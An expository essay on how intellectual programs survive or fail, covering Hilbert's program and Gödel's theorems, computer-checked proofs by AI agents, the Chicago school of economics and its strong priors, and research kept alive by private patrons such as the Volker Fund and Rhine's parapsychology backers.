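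From about 1917 Hilbert and his assistant Paul Bernays developed a plan to settle such doubts for good. It had two steps.

1. Write mathematics as a formal system, with a fixed list of symbols, axioms and rules of inference. A proof is then a finite series of formulas, and anyone can check it without knowing what the symbols mean.
2. Prove that no such series ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. This proof should use only elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols, which Hilbert called finitary and thought nobody could doubt.

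Hilbert wanted a consistency proof because it would justify using infinite sets even if they do not exist. Suppose someone uses a formal system with infinite sets to prove that an equation has no solution in whole numbers. If there were a solution, a person could check it by ordinary arithmetic, and that calculation would also be a proof in the system, so the system would contain a contradiction. A finitary proof that the system is consistent would therefore also show that the equation has no solution.

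Hilbert wanted the axioms of arithmetic to be consistent and also to settle every question in the subject. In 1928 he and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical method to decide whether any given statement follows from logic alone.

### The quarrel with Brouwer

The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer thought Hilbert was defending the wrong thing. In Brouwer's philosophy, intuitionism, mathematics consists of mental constructions, and a statement is true only if someone has a way of proving it. He therefore refused to apply the law of excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or false, to statements about infinite collections.

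A standard example shows what he would have given up. Are there irrational numbers *a* and *b* for which *a*^*b* is rational? Consider √2^√2. If it is rational, the answer is yes. If it is irrational, raise it to the power √2, which gives 2, and the answer is again yes. Brouwer would not have accepted this as a proof, because it does not tell anyone which pair of numbers works. (The solution of Hilbert's seventh problem later showed that √2^√2 is irrational, so the second pair does.)

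Hilbert had made his name around 1890 with a proof of this kind, which showed that certain algebraic objects exist but did not construct them. He compared giving up the excluded middle to forbidding a boxer to use his fists. He was also alarmed when Hermann Weyl, his most gifted former student, sided with Brouwer in 1921.

Hilbert had plenty of influence to use against an opponent. He had helped make Göttingen the world's leading center for mathematics, had supervised nearly 70 doctoral students, and was a chief editor of *Mathematische Annalen*, the most prestigious journal in the field. Brouwer was also on its editorial board. In October 1928 Hilbert wrote to him that they could no longer work together because their views on fundamental matters were incompatible. Albert Einstein, another chief editor, refused to take sides and called the affair a war of frogs and mice. The editors and the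 publisher eventually dissolved the board and appointed a smaller one without Brouwer.

Hilbert may not have done this to suppress intuitionism. Earlier that year the two had quarreled over a congress in Bologna. Brouwer had urged Germans to boycott it after their years of exclusion from international meetings, but Hilbert led the German delegation. Hilbert was also seriously ill and, according to Brouwer's biographer, Dirk van Dalen, feared that Brouwer would control the journal after his death.

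The dismissal hurt Brouwer badly, and he published little for years afterwards, but other people continued to study his ideas. In 1930 his student Arend Heyting published formal rules for intuitionist logic, and in 1933 Gödel used them to prove that if Brouwer's arithmetic is consistent, then ordinary arithmetic is too. Intuitionism was therefore no safer from contradiction than the classical mathematics Hilbert defended, at least for arithmetic, and people could accept Gödel's proof without accepting either philosophy.

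### What Gödel proved

Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem at a conference in Königsberg in September 1930, when he was 24. The next day, Hilbert said "We must know, we will know" at the end of a speech in the same city.

Gödel's argument applies to any formal system that is consistent, includes basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a mechanical procedure can list.

1. Give every formula a number. If the symbol 0 has code 1 and the symbol = has code 2, one can encode "0 = 0" as 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. A proof is a series of formulas, so it gets a number too.
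2. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation. Whether one number encodes a proof of the formula that another number encodes is a question of arithmetic, which the system can express and answer in each particular case.
3. Use this to build a sentence, G, that is true if and only if no number encodes a proof of G.
4. Suppose the system proved G. Some number would encode that proof, and by calculating with it one could prove in the system that G is false. The system would then be inconsistent. So if it is consistent, G has no proof, and G is therefore true.
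5. Suppose the system proved that G is false. It would then prove that some number encodes a proof of G, while also proving of 0, 1, 2 and every other particular number that it does not. Gödel had to assume that the system does not behave this way. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser changed the sentence so that ordinary consistency is enough.

The system therefore neither proves nor refutes G, even though G is true.

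The second theorem comes from step 4, which shows that if the system is consistent, then G has no proof. That argument is elementary enough to write out as a proof inside the system. If the system could also prove that it is consistent, the two proofs together would give a proof of G, which step 4 excludes. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. John von Neumann, who had worked on Hilbert's program and heard Gödel in Königsberg, derived this result independently within weeks, but Gödel had already sent it to a journal.

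Gödel's theorems are narrower than people often think. One can prove G in a stronger system, for instance by adding an axiom that the first system is consistent, so Gödel did not show that some truths are beyond any proof. The stronger system then has an unprovable sentence of its own. The theorems also do not apply to all of mathematics. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete, as is elementary geometry, and a mechanical procedure can decide every question in either.

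Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out Hilbert's hope for a list of axioms that settles every question in arithmetic. If all finitary reasoning can be expressed within arithmetic, as nearly everyone now thinks, the second theorem rules out a finitary proof that arithmetic is consistent. It then also rules out such a proof for set theory, which is stronger than arithmetic.

Gödel's incompleteness theorems led von Neumann to give up on the program almost at once, but Hilbert still defended it. In 1934 he wrote that Gödel had shown only that finitary reasoning must be used in a sharper way. Gödel himself had allowed in 1931 that there might be finitary arguments that arithmetic could not express, but nobody ever found one. By 1934 the Nazis had driven Bernays and many other mathematicians out of Göttingen. That destroyed Hilbert's school as an institution, though Gödel had already undermined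 its program.

### Gentzen's proof and what it assumes

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen, another of Hilbert's assistants, proved that arithmetic is consistent. His proof used one principle that cannot be proved within arithmetic, so it did not contradict Gödel.

A game shows the idea behind it. A player has some gold coins and some silver ones. On each turn the player must either give up a silver coin, or give up a gold coin and take any finite number of silver coins in exchange. The player might trade one gold coin for a billion silver ones, but the game still has to end, because the gold runs out and after that the silver does. Mathematicians describe such positions with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. Gentzen needed a much longer series of ordinals, up to one called ε₀, which is the limit of

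ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), …

where ω is the first infinite ordinal.

Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in arithmetic. He showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another proof of a contradiction with a smaller ordinal. If there were one such proof, repeating this step would produce an endless descending sequence of ordinals. Gentzen assumed that no such sequence exists below ε₀. Everything else in his argument is finitary.

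Whether Gentzen's proof rescues the program depends on whether its assumption is more obvious than its result. The logician Alfred Tarski joked that the proof had made him more confident in the consistency of arithmetic by an epsilon, the mathematical symbol for a tiny amount. Few people had seriously doubted arithmetic, so the proof offers little reassurance. Bernays and others proposed widening the accepted methods to include it, which in Lakatos's terms would change the protective belt to save the core. But Hilbert had wanted a proof that even Brouwer would have to accept, and each widening makes that harder to claim.

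The proof was more useful for measuring exactly how much one has to add to finitary reasoning to prove arithmetic consistent. Logicians have since found the corresponding ordinals for many other systems, and this work became a central part of proof theory, the mathematical study of proofs that Hilbert founded. Proof theorists also achieved part of Hilbert's original goal. In the 1980s Stephen Simpson, building on work by Harvey Friedman, showed that one can prove many standard theorems about infinite objects in a system that finitary reasoning justifies.

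### Turing's definition of computation

Hilbert and Ackermann asked for a mechanical decision method. Proving that no such method existed would require defining what counts as a method, which would not be necessary if someone simply found one. Turing, then a student at Cambridge, learned of the problem in a course taught by Max Newman and solved it in 1936.

Turing thought about what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper, and reduced it to a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, according to a finite table of instructions. He also described a universal machine that can imitate any other machine whose table is written on its tape, which is the idea of a computer that runs stored programs.

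The usual modern version of Turing's impossibility proof starts by assuming that a program H can always tell whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. One could then write another program, D, that takes the text of a program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite, running forever if the answer is yes and stopping if it is no. When given its own text, D would stop exactly when it runs forever, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. Turing then showed how to write, for any machine, a logical formula that is valid exactly when the machine reaches a certain point, so a method for deciding whether any logical formula is valid would give the impossible H. Alonzo Church, at Princeton, had reached the same answer slightly earlier using a different definition of computability, which turned out to be equivalent.

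### Computer-checked proof

Hilbert only needed to know that mathematicians could write out their work in a formal system, and he never expected them to do it. Computers made writing proofs this way practical. Lean, the program that checked the Riemann hypothesis, has a small kernel that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules.

Until 2026 people had formalized only a small part of advanced mathematics, because the work was so slow. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents had written in 11 days under one researcher. In October the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of every finite system of symmetries. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages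 spread over many papers, and few people had ever understood all of it. Axiom Math's agents took 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis went further, because there was no published human proof to formalize. It consisted of 175,187 files with about 17 million lines of code. On the day of the announcement, Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, pointed out that experts still had to check which statement Lean had verified. Lean's kernel cannot detect a misstated theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with a statement of the hypothesis that specialists had already vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

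These checks raised two of Hilbert's questions again. The first is whether a proof may use the excluded middle. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of these is a form of the axiom of choice, from which Lean users derive the excluded middle, so Brouwer would not have accepted the proof as it stands. The second question is whether Lean's logic is consistent. Two of the checkers come with a proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, but that proof relies on set theory. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some outside assumption of this kind unavoidable.

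Checking a proof is also different from understanding it. An expert quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* said that Alpöge's outline reads as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of AI, but it still rests on thirteen statements that it does not prove in ordinary mathematical language. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the problem, expects the path to human understanding to be arduous (*Millennium Prize Problems Update*, 2026). Five days after the announcement, a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Hilbert called for this sort of work in his unpublished problem about the simplest proof.

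### Why the problems outlasted the program

A mathematician can solve a precise problem without sharing the views of the person who set it. Brouwer solved special cases of Hilbert's fifth problem, on continuous groups of symmetries, before he and Hilbert fell out. Matiyasevich and his colleagues solved the tenth problem by showing that the procedure Hilbert wanted does not exist. Hilbert had said in 1900 that impossibility proofs would count as solutions, so even results that went against his expectations were successes for his list.

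The list lasted partly because its problems were precise and partly because Hilbert was famous, so solving one could make a career. Weyl said that whoever did so joined the "honors class" of mathematicians. Precision did not guarantee that a problem was important. Dehn settled the third within months, and it had little influence on other work for decades. The sixth is much looser, and people have worked on it for over a century, but they made progress by picking out specific questions that they could answer.

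The program's philosophical aim was to show, by reasoning nobody could doubt, that mathematics is secure. Hilbert pursued this by turning "proof", "consistent" and "decidable" into things that mathematicians could study. That is why Gödel could refute him so quickly and why few people disputed the result. The definitions also remained useful afterwards, because Turing needed a precise idea of a formal proof to ask whether a machine could find one. Brouwer never put his philosophy in a form that a theorem could contradict, and a few mathematicians still hold it.

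## The Chicago school of economics and its strong priors

Economists can seldom refute a theory conclusively, because they can rarely experiment on a whole economy, their data are noisy, and a study that contradicts the theory may be wrong. Economists at the University of Chicago responded by trusting their theory of markets more than most individual findings. They won several important arguments this way, and by the 1980s economists across the United States had adopted many of their methods.

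Chicago economists worked from price theory, which explains how buyers and sellers respond to prices and how prices adjust until supply matches demand. Economists everywhere used it, but those at Chicago thought real markets usually work about as well as the ones in the theory. They also applied the theory to subjects such as crime and marriage.

### Three generations

Frank Knight and Jacob Viner taught price theory at Chicago in the 1930s, alongside their younger colleague Henry Simons. They favored free markets but had doubts about them. Knight denied that markets reward people fairly, and Simons wanted the government to break up large corporations and take over the railroads.

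Milton Friedman, who had studied under Knight and Viner, joined the faculty in 1946, the year Simons died and Viner left for Princeton. Aaron Director, Friedman's brother-in-law, came to the law school that year with money from the Volker Fund, a private charity. George Stigler, a student of Knight's, followed in 1958 and Ronald Coase in 1964. This second generation worried less about big business. Stigler and Director came to think that monopolies rarely last without government help.

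In the third generation, Gary Becker used price theory to study discrimination, crime and the family. Robert Lucas argued that people forecast the economy about as well as the available information allows, and Eugene Fama argued that share prices already reflect what investors know. Friedman had taught both Becker and Lucas.

*Identifying a “Chicago School” of Economics* (Medema, 2023) traces the dispute over whether this was a single school to the 1940s. The economist Herbert Stein remembered telling Viner in about 1941 that his government office had little use for the Chicago School. Viner answered that he was not a member of it. In 1962 Laurence Miller described one school with two generations, whose members treated actual markets as if they were ideal. Martin Bronfenbrenner replied that there were two schools, one before 1946 and one after, and Stigler denied that Chicago was so distinctive.

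*Price Theory as Prophylactic Against Popular Fallacies*, a review of the school's writings, also argues for a break after Knight, Viner and Simons. That seems right on policy, since Simons feared private monopoly far more than Stigler did. But Friedman's generation kept the theory they had learned from Knight and Viner, and added most of the confidence that real markets fit it.

### The course, the examinations and the workshops

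Graduate students learned this way of thinking in the price theory course. Collier, an economist who publishes old teaching materials, has reprinted Friedman's readings, problems and exam for 1951–52, and found Becker on the class roll. Friedman liked practical puzzles. One set of questions among his papers is about what determines the price of a substitute when a military draft lets men hire one. The department admitted many students and failed a large share of them in its examinations, so students had to learn to answer such questions to get a Chicago doctorate.

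Students then did their research in workshops. According to a department announcement that Collier reprints, Friedman and Phillip Cagan ran the money and banking workshop in 1955–56 with four assistants and fellows. An economist who attended Friedman's workshop recalled in Policy Options that Friedman allowed no spectators. Everyone had to present a paper at some point and read the others' papers beforehand, and the group went through each paper page by page. Harry Johnson and Robert Mundell ran their international economics workshop quite differently, often with no paper.

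The workshops may explain the school's success better than its members' talent. Emmett (2011), in *Sharpening Tools in the Workshop*, doubts that Chicago economists were naturally more brilliant than other economists. He credits T. W. Schultz, who headed the department from 1946 to 1962 and believed that good research depends on good organization. Schultz's workshops were partly meant to be a laboratory for applied economics. They gave students shared tools and a supply of problems, and Emmett thinks this turned the Chicago approach into normal science. The department of the 1930s had been much more varied. As Emmett recounts elsewhere, it also included quantitative economists and institutionalists, who studied laws and customs more than prices.

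Friedman's rules must have caught many mistakes. But people who share an assumption tend to look harder for mistakes in papers that contradict it, so a paper that confirms it can get through with weaker evidence.

### Reder's "tight prior"

Unless they had strong evidence to the contrary, Chicago economists assumed that the prices and quantities they observed were close to those of a competitive market in long-run equilibrium. In such a market, people have already made every trade that would benefit both sides. Melvin Reder, who taught at Chicago's business school, described this assumption in *Chicago Economics: Permanence and Change* (1982) and called it "tight prior equilibrium".

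Reder listed four things an economist can do with a finding that contradicts the theory:

1. Re-examine the data to see whether the finding is a mistake.
2. Redefine the variables or add new ones, so that the behavior turns out to be rational after all.
3. Change the theory to allow for people who do not act rationally.
4. Leave the finding as a puzzle for later research.

Chicago economists strongly resisted explaining surprising results by saying that people are irrational. Their resistance is close to what Lakatos recommended, since it protects the core of the theory and attributes the surprise to something else. It also has a practical benefit, because an economist who can explain any surprise by irrationality will stop looking for other causes, such as a tax or a hidden cost.

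### How far a strong prior should bend

Suppose an economist is 99 percent sure that a higher minimum wage reduces employment, and a study finds that it does not. Studies sometimes go wrong, so assume there is a 10 percent chance of such a result if the economist is right and an 80 percent chance if the economist is wrong. By Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (0.1 / 0.8)

The odds fall from 99 to 1 to about 12 to 1, so the economist should still be 93 percent sure. At this point, the economist can reasonably think the study is probably mistaken. Further independent studies with the same result should change that.

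| Contrary studies so far | Starts at 50%, revises each time | Starts at 99%, revises each time | Starts at 99%, explains each study away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 11% | 93% | 99% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 61% | 99% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 16% | 99% |

The economist in the last column goes back to the original 99 percent for every study, concludes that the study is probably wrong and forgets about it. Each judgment looks sensible on its own, but no number of studies could change this person's mind. The economist ignores how unlikely it is that all the studies went wrong. If each of the three had a 10 percent chance of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all three did would be one in a thousand.

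If all three studies used the same faulty data, the economist could stay near 93 percent. So a defender of the theory who can point to a single flaw shared by all the contrary studies is in a much better position than one who needs a separate excuse for each.

The minimum wage was a real test of this kind. According to an article from Chicago Booth, the university's business school, most economists thought it obvious that a higher minimum wage reduces employment until David Card and Alan Krueger published a contrary finding in 1994. New Jersey had raised its minimum from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighboring Pennsylvania had not. Card and Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the change and found that employment in New Jersey rose slightly relative to Pennsylvania.

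James Buchanan, a Nobel laureate with a Chicago doctorate, responded that no self-respecting economist would make such a claim, just as no physicist would say that water runs uphill. Yet Stigler had shown in 1946 how a minimum wage could increase employment. An employer with little competition for workers may hire fewer of them to keep wages low, and a minimum wage removes the reason to do so. Stigler thought such employers were too rare to matter.

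Later evidence has been mixed. A 2019 study of 138 state minimum-wage increases found almost no loss of low-wage jobs, but a 2022 review by David Neumark and Peter Shirley concluded that most American studies do find some loss. In 2013, when Chicago's business school asked a panel of leading economists whether a $9 federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, about a third agreed and a third disagreed. Economists therefore had good reason to question Card and Krueger's result, but not to be as certain as Buchanan was.

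### The inflation prediction

The school's best success came from applying its assumption about rational behavior to unemployment. In 1960 Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow estimated that the United States could have about 3 percent unemployment if it accepted 4 or 5 percent inflation, though they warned that the trade-off might shift. Friedman, in a December 1967 lecture, and Edmund Phelps, working separately at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that the trade-off could not last.

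Inflation lowers unemployment, they reasoned, only while it surprises people. If prices rise faster than workers expected when they agreed to their wages, labor becomes cheaper and firms hire more. Workers then notice and ask for larger raises. In a simple version:

inflation = expected inflation + (normal unemployment − actual unemployment)

Suppose normal unemployment is 5 percent, the government keeps it at 4 percent, and people expect whatever inflation they had last year. If inflation starts at 2 percent, it will rise by one point a year and reach 12 percent after ten years. Once the government gives up and lets unemployment return to 5 percent, inflation will stop rising but won't fall.

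In 1969 unemployment averaged 3.5 percent and prices rose by about 5.5 percent. In 1975 unemployment was 8.5 percent and prices rose by about 9 percent, which the old trade-off between inflation and unemployment could not explain. Lucas and Thomas Sargent told a Federal Reserve conference in 1978 that the Keynesian predictions had been "wildly incorrect". The rise in oil prices after 1973 also pushed up both inflation and unemployment, so the decade was not a clean test. Still, Friedman and Phelps had published their forecast in advance, and many Keynesians changed their models because of it. Since Phelps did not belong to the Chicago school, the argument deserves more of the credit than the school does.

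Chicago economists were less successful when they made stronger claims. If people forecast as well as Lucas thought, a central bank should be able to lower inflation without a deep recession, provided people believe its announcement that it will. The Federal Reserve announced such a policy in 1979, and unemployment reached 10.8 percent in 1982. Defenders of the theory answered that people had not believed the announcement. That may be true, but nobody had measured beforehand whether people believed it. Friedman wanted central banks to keep the money supply growing at a steady rate, but conceded in 2003 that targeting the money supply had not been a success.

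### Coase's dinner at Director's house

In 1959 Coase, who was about to move to the University of Virginia, argued that court rulings often do not determine how people use resources. His example was an English case in which a confectioner's machinery disturbed the doctor next door. Suppose the doctor would have to spend $200 to work elsewhere, and the confectioner would lose $100 by stopping the machines. If the doctor has a right to quiet, the confectioner will not pay the $200 or more needed to buy it. If the confectioner has a right to make noise, the doctor can pay him $150 to stop. The machines stop in either case, and the ruling affects only who bears the cost.

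Chicago economists thought Coase's argument was a mistake. *What Happened on Blackstone Avenue?* (Medema 2024) reconstructs the dispute from letters. Director accepted the argument when the amount of harm was fixed, but not when it could grow. If ranchers did not have to pay for the crops their cattle trampled, he wrote, there would be too many cattle. He also imagined firms producing vibrations so that people would pay them to stop.

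In early 1960, Coase defended his view before about twenty Chicago economists at Director's house. Stigler later said they voted 20 to 1 against Coase at the start and 21 to 0 for him at the end. Coase called the vote fiction, but agreed that almost no one had sided with him at first. His main argument was that a rancher who keeps an extra steer gives up the money the farmer would have paid to be rid of it, so the trampled crops cost the rancher as much as if the law made him compensate the farmer.

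Medema thinks the guests changed their minds less than in the legend, because they already accepted half of the argument. They probably also left believing a version of it that is false, because bargaining costs money. If lawyers would charge the doctor and the confectioner more than $100 to arrange their deal, the deal is not worth making and the noise continues, so the court's decision matters. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Coase assumed at first that bargaining was free and then spent most of the paper on what happens when it is not. Yalcintas quotes his later remark that he would probably never have written it if the Chicago economists had not thought he was wrong.

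The dinner shows that an outsider with a good argument could persuade Chicago economists. But Coase was arguing that markets work even better than his hosts had thought. Johnson told him the next day that it was very hard to convince people at Chicago of this. It would have been harder still to convince them that markets work worse than they thought.

### Thaler and the anomalies

Richard Thaler, an economist at Cornell, spent the 1980s collecting findings that did not fit the assumption of rational behavior. In one experiment, he, Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch gave coffee mugs to 22 of 44 students and let them trade. Because the mugs were handed out at random, price theory predicts that about half of them, or 11, would be traded to students who valued them more. In four rounds there were never more than four trades. Owners typically wanted about twice as much as the other students would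 pay. The same students had traded as predicted when the goods were tokens with a fixed cash value, so confusion about the rules was not the reason.

This was also a problem for Coase's argument. If people value a thing more because they own it, a court's decision about who owns it can affect who ends up with it, even when bargaining costs nothing.

Equitable Growth's *Richard Thaler Misbehaves–or, Rather, Behaves* quotes a review of Thaler's memoir that accuses economists of increasingly desperate efforts to deny such findings. Some did resist, but the *Journal of Political Economy*, which Chicago economists edit, published the mug experiment in 1990. Chicago hired Thaler in 1995, though into its business school rather than the economics department, where Friedman and Becker had taught. Merton Miller, a Nobel laureate at the business school, said he had not blocked the appointment because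 each generation has to make its own mistakes. Most of Thaler's new colleagues kept their own views. He won a Nobel Prize in 2017 while still at Chicago.

Fama, for example, had a general answer to anomalies in the stock market. To show that a share is too cheap, an economist needs a theory of how much investors should earn for taking its risks. If cheap shares earn unusually high returns, either investors have mispriced them or the theory has left out a risk. In the early 1990s Fama and Kenneth French found that shares with low prices relative to the companies' accounting value earned more than the standard theory predicted. They proposed that these companies carried a risk the theory had left out, while behavioral economists thought investors had been too gloomy about them. Fama's argument is logically sound, but it lets an economist explain almost any anomaly as a new kind of risk.

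His theory has done better as practical advice. In 1968 Michael Jensen, a Chicago student, examined 115 American mutual funds and found that, on average, their managers did not choose shares well enough to cover their fees. Later research has mostly supported this finding. Investors have since moved trillions of dollars into index funds, which hold the whole market rather than trying to beat it.

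### The 2008 crisis

American house prices fell by more than a quarter after 2006, and the losses nearly brought down the banking system. In *How Did Economists Get It So Wrong?* (2009), Paul Krugman faulted economists for mistaking elegant mathematics for truth. He thought their faith in efficient markets had kept them from seeing the housing bubble, and that Chicago economists who opposed government spending to fight the recession were repeating errors from the 1930s.

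John Cochrane, then at Chicago's business school and married to Fama's daughter, replied that Krugman had misunderstood the theory. An efficient market can crash, because prices change when news arrives. The theory predicts only that nobody can reliably foresee the crash, and hardly anybody had. He added that regulators had also failed to foresee it, so the crisis did not justify giving them more control.

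Cochrane was right that a crash does not contradict the claim that prices are unpredictable. But people had also used the theory to argue that prices are roughly correct, and that regulators could therefore leave banks to judge their own risks. Prices can be unpredictable and still badly wrong, so Jensen's results on mutual funds are no evidence that prices are roughly correct, and the housing market is evidence that they are not.

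Chicago economists reacted in different ways. Raghuram Rajan, on leave from the business school, had warned in 2005 that bankers' pay encouraged them to take hidden risks. Richard Posner, a federal judge and one of the founders of Chicago's economic approach to law, announced in 2009 that he had become a Keynesian. Fama and Cochrane did not change their position. Elsewhere the strong prior had already weakened, mainly because cheap computers and large datasets let economists compare places that changed a law with similar places that did not. A student could now publish a surprising result about wages or schools without showing that it fitted price theory.

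### Judges who studied economics

The school's influence reached beyond economists. Henry Manne graduated from Chicago's law school in 1952, when Director was changing the way many of its students thought. In the 1970s Manne created institutes that taught economics to law professors and federal judges (Gindis and Medema 2022). The judges' course was short and intensive, and its teachers included Friedman as well as Samuelson, who was not a follower of the Chicago school.

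Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, measured the course's effect on judges' decisions. Almost half of all federal judges took it between 1976 and 1999. Using every published opinion of the federal appeals courts and one million criminal sentences from the district courts, they compared each judge's decisions before and after the course. After taking it, judges used more economic language, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and gave harsher sentences. In the paper's 2022 version, they also reported that judges decided economic cases more conservatively and antitrust cases more leniently.

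In a 2017 draft, Ash and colleagues estimated the difference in sentences at about 20 percent, or ten months, for the period after 2005, when the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Booker* gave judges more freedom over sentencing. The estimate may have changed in later revisions.

Judges who were already moving to the right might have been keener to attend, which would produce the same pattern. This is less likely because the course was popular with judges of all backgrounds, was often oversubscribed, and admitted judges in the order they applied. Courts also assign appeals judges to panels at random. Crooked Timber's *Law and Economics* (2018), which discusses an early draft, quotes the finding that judges who had just sat with a trained colleague decided their next cases differently. Since they had not chosen that colleague, their own politics cannot explain the change.

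This is good evidence that the course changed judges' decisions, but it does not show that the decisions got better. The same draft suggests that judges had learned a simple theory of deterrence, in which longer sentences lead people to commit fewer crimes. Becker's own theory, from 1968, gives equal importance to the chance of being caught, which a judge cannot affect. Criminologists have since found that the chance of being caught deters people considerably more than the length of the sentence does.

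## Schools kept alive by private patrons

The Volker Fund, the charity whose money brought Aaron Director to Chicago's law school in 1946, also supported economists whom American universities did not want to pay. A patron like this can keep an unpopular idea alive until the evidence supports it, or keep funding it after the evidence turns against it, and at least one patron, an air conditioner manufacturer, did both at the same time.

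### The Volker Fund's economists

William Volker sold home furnishings in Kansas City and put half of his fortune into a charitable fund in 1932. McVicar's *Aggressive Philanthropy* describes him as a progressive who anonymously paid strangers' rent and hospital bills. His nephew, Harold Luhnow, distrusted government and turned the fund toward free-market economics. When Volker died in 1947, he left the fund another $15 million.

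Luhnow's best-known beneficiaries were two Austrian-born economists, Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, who argued that governments cannot plan an economy well. According to *A Special Meeting*, Hayek met Luhnow in 1945 while touring the United States to promote his book *The Road to Serfdom*. Philanthropy Roundtable's *William Volker* mentions a $2,000 check to Hayek dated May 7 of that year. In 1946 Luhnow gave $30,000 to start the Foundation for Economic Education, which promoted free markets. The next year he paid for Milton Friedman and two others to attend the first meeting of the Mont Pèlerin Society, Hayek's international group of free-market thinkers.

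McVicar says that no American institution would pay Mises or Hayek, so Luhnow persuaded New York University to take Mises and Chicago to take Hayek by covering almost all of their salaries. Mises was a visiting professor whom the university did not pay, but Mises Wire reports that five foundations, including Volker, shared the cost at least once. Mitch (2015), in *Morality versus Money*, disputes the common view that Hayek's post at Chicago was a consolation prize. The economics department had briefly considered him in 1946, without his knowledge and without much interest. Chicago's Committee on Social Thought, a separate department, recruited him in 1950, so some academics wanted him, though they didn't have to fund his salary.

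The fund probably did more to spread free-market ideas than to improve them. Hayek won a Nobel Prize in 1974, and McVicar counts five later Nobel laureates among the free-market economists whose early research the fund supported. These prizes suggest that the fund protected good ideas, but Hayek had published his most admired economic essay, on how prices convey information that no planner could collect, in 1945, before he moved to Chicago. He also had little influence on the Chicago economists while he was there.

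At a staff meeting in February 1962, Luhnow said that he had a spiritual power that might enter even the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Days later he closed the fund he had built and dismissed most of the staff, whom he considered irreligious. He replaced the fund with a center whose employees, including a historian who denied the Holocaust, had to be committed to God. The center collapsed within two years. The free-market movement survived because by then many of the fund's beneficiaries had university posts or organizations of their own.

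### Rhine's search for psychic powers

J. B. Rhine, a botanist by training, started testing people for extrasensory perception (ESP) at Duke University in 1930. Psi Encyclopedia's *Joseph Banks Rhine* reports that a small university grant paid for the first tests. He later had people guess the order of a pack of 25 cards, five each of five symbols. Random guessing would average 5 correct per pack, and almost always between 4.4 and 5.6 over 100 packs. One of Rhine's students averaged about 8 over several hundred packs.

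Such a score could not be explained by luck, but it could have resulted from poor controls. Subjects might have seen the symbols through the backs of the cards or picked up hints from the experimenter, and the scorer might have made mistakes. When psychologists at other universities repeated the tests, they mostly found nothing. At Princeton, 132 people made 25,064 guesses and showed no sign of ESP.

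Donors kept Rhine's parapsychology laboratory at Duke going. Frances Bolton, an Ohio heiress who later served in Congress, supported it in the 1930s, and Chester Carlson, who invented the process behind the Xerox machine, supported Rhine in the 1960s. After Rhine retired in 1965, the laboratory left Duke and became part of an independently funded foundation, according to Duke University Libraries' *Early Studies in Parapsychology at Duke*. When Carlson died in 1968, he left $1 million to the University of Virginia for similar research.

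In 1974, when colleagues caught the director of Rhine's laboratory faking results, Rhine reported the fraud in his own journal. But the donors wanted someone to look for psychic powers, and a failed experiment was no reason to stop looking. Parapsychologists could always suppose that the participants lacked psychic ability or that a skeptical experimenter had inhibited them. They still have no experiment that skeptics can reliably repeat.

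### From anti-gravity to gravitational waves

Roger Babson, who made several fortunes in finance, blamed gravity for his sister's drowning and called it "Our Enemy No. 1" in an essay. In January 1949 he started the Gravity Research Foundation, which held an annual essay contest. According to the foundation's own history, the first announcement put off the best scientists because it asked for anti-gravity devices and materials that block gravity.

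Physicists had good reason to stay away. A metal screen blocks an electric field because positive and negative charges in the metal move until they cancel it. Mass comes in only one kind, so no material can cancel gravity this way. The physicist Bryce DeWitt made this argument in an essay that won the $1,000 prize in 1953. *Behind the scenes of the 1957 Chapel Hill Conference* (Rickles, 2021) reports that DeWitt wrote it in one evening, called the search for anti-gravity a waste of time, and added that real research on gravity needed money. Babson's associate George Rideout sent the essay to possible donors and persuaded Babson to open the contest to any essay on gravitation. Stephen Hawking later entered it.

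Rideout knew Agnew Bahnson, an air-conditioning manufacturer who hoped to build an anti-gravity flying machine. Bahnson offered to fund an institute for DeWitt, who at first took him for a crank. John Wheeler, who had recently begun to work on gravity, urged DeWitt to reconsider, and the institute opened at the University of North Carolina in Chapel Hill. *The Chapel Hill Conference in Context* (Rickles, 2011) describes how physicists reshaped Bahnson's plan. Richard Feynman doubted that an industrial institute would give researchers enough freedom to change topics, but he supported the plan once he learned that the institute would be part of a university. Wheeler had Bahnson tone down a proposal titled "The Glorious Quest" and print a notice on all publicity that the institute had nothing to do with anti-gravity.

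Bahnson accepted all this and kept paying for his own anti-gravity experiments separately. He sometimes asked DeWitt to assess them, and the answers always disappointed him.

In 1957 the institute held a conference at which physicists argued about whether gravitational waves could carry energy. Feynman imagined two beads that slide along a rod with some friction. A passing wave would push the beads back and forth, and the friction would warm the rod with energy that could come only from the wave. The argument helped persuade physicists to look for the waves, which they first detected in 2015.

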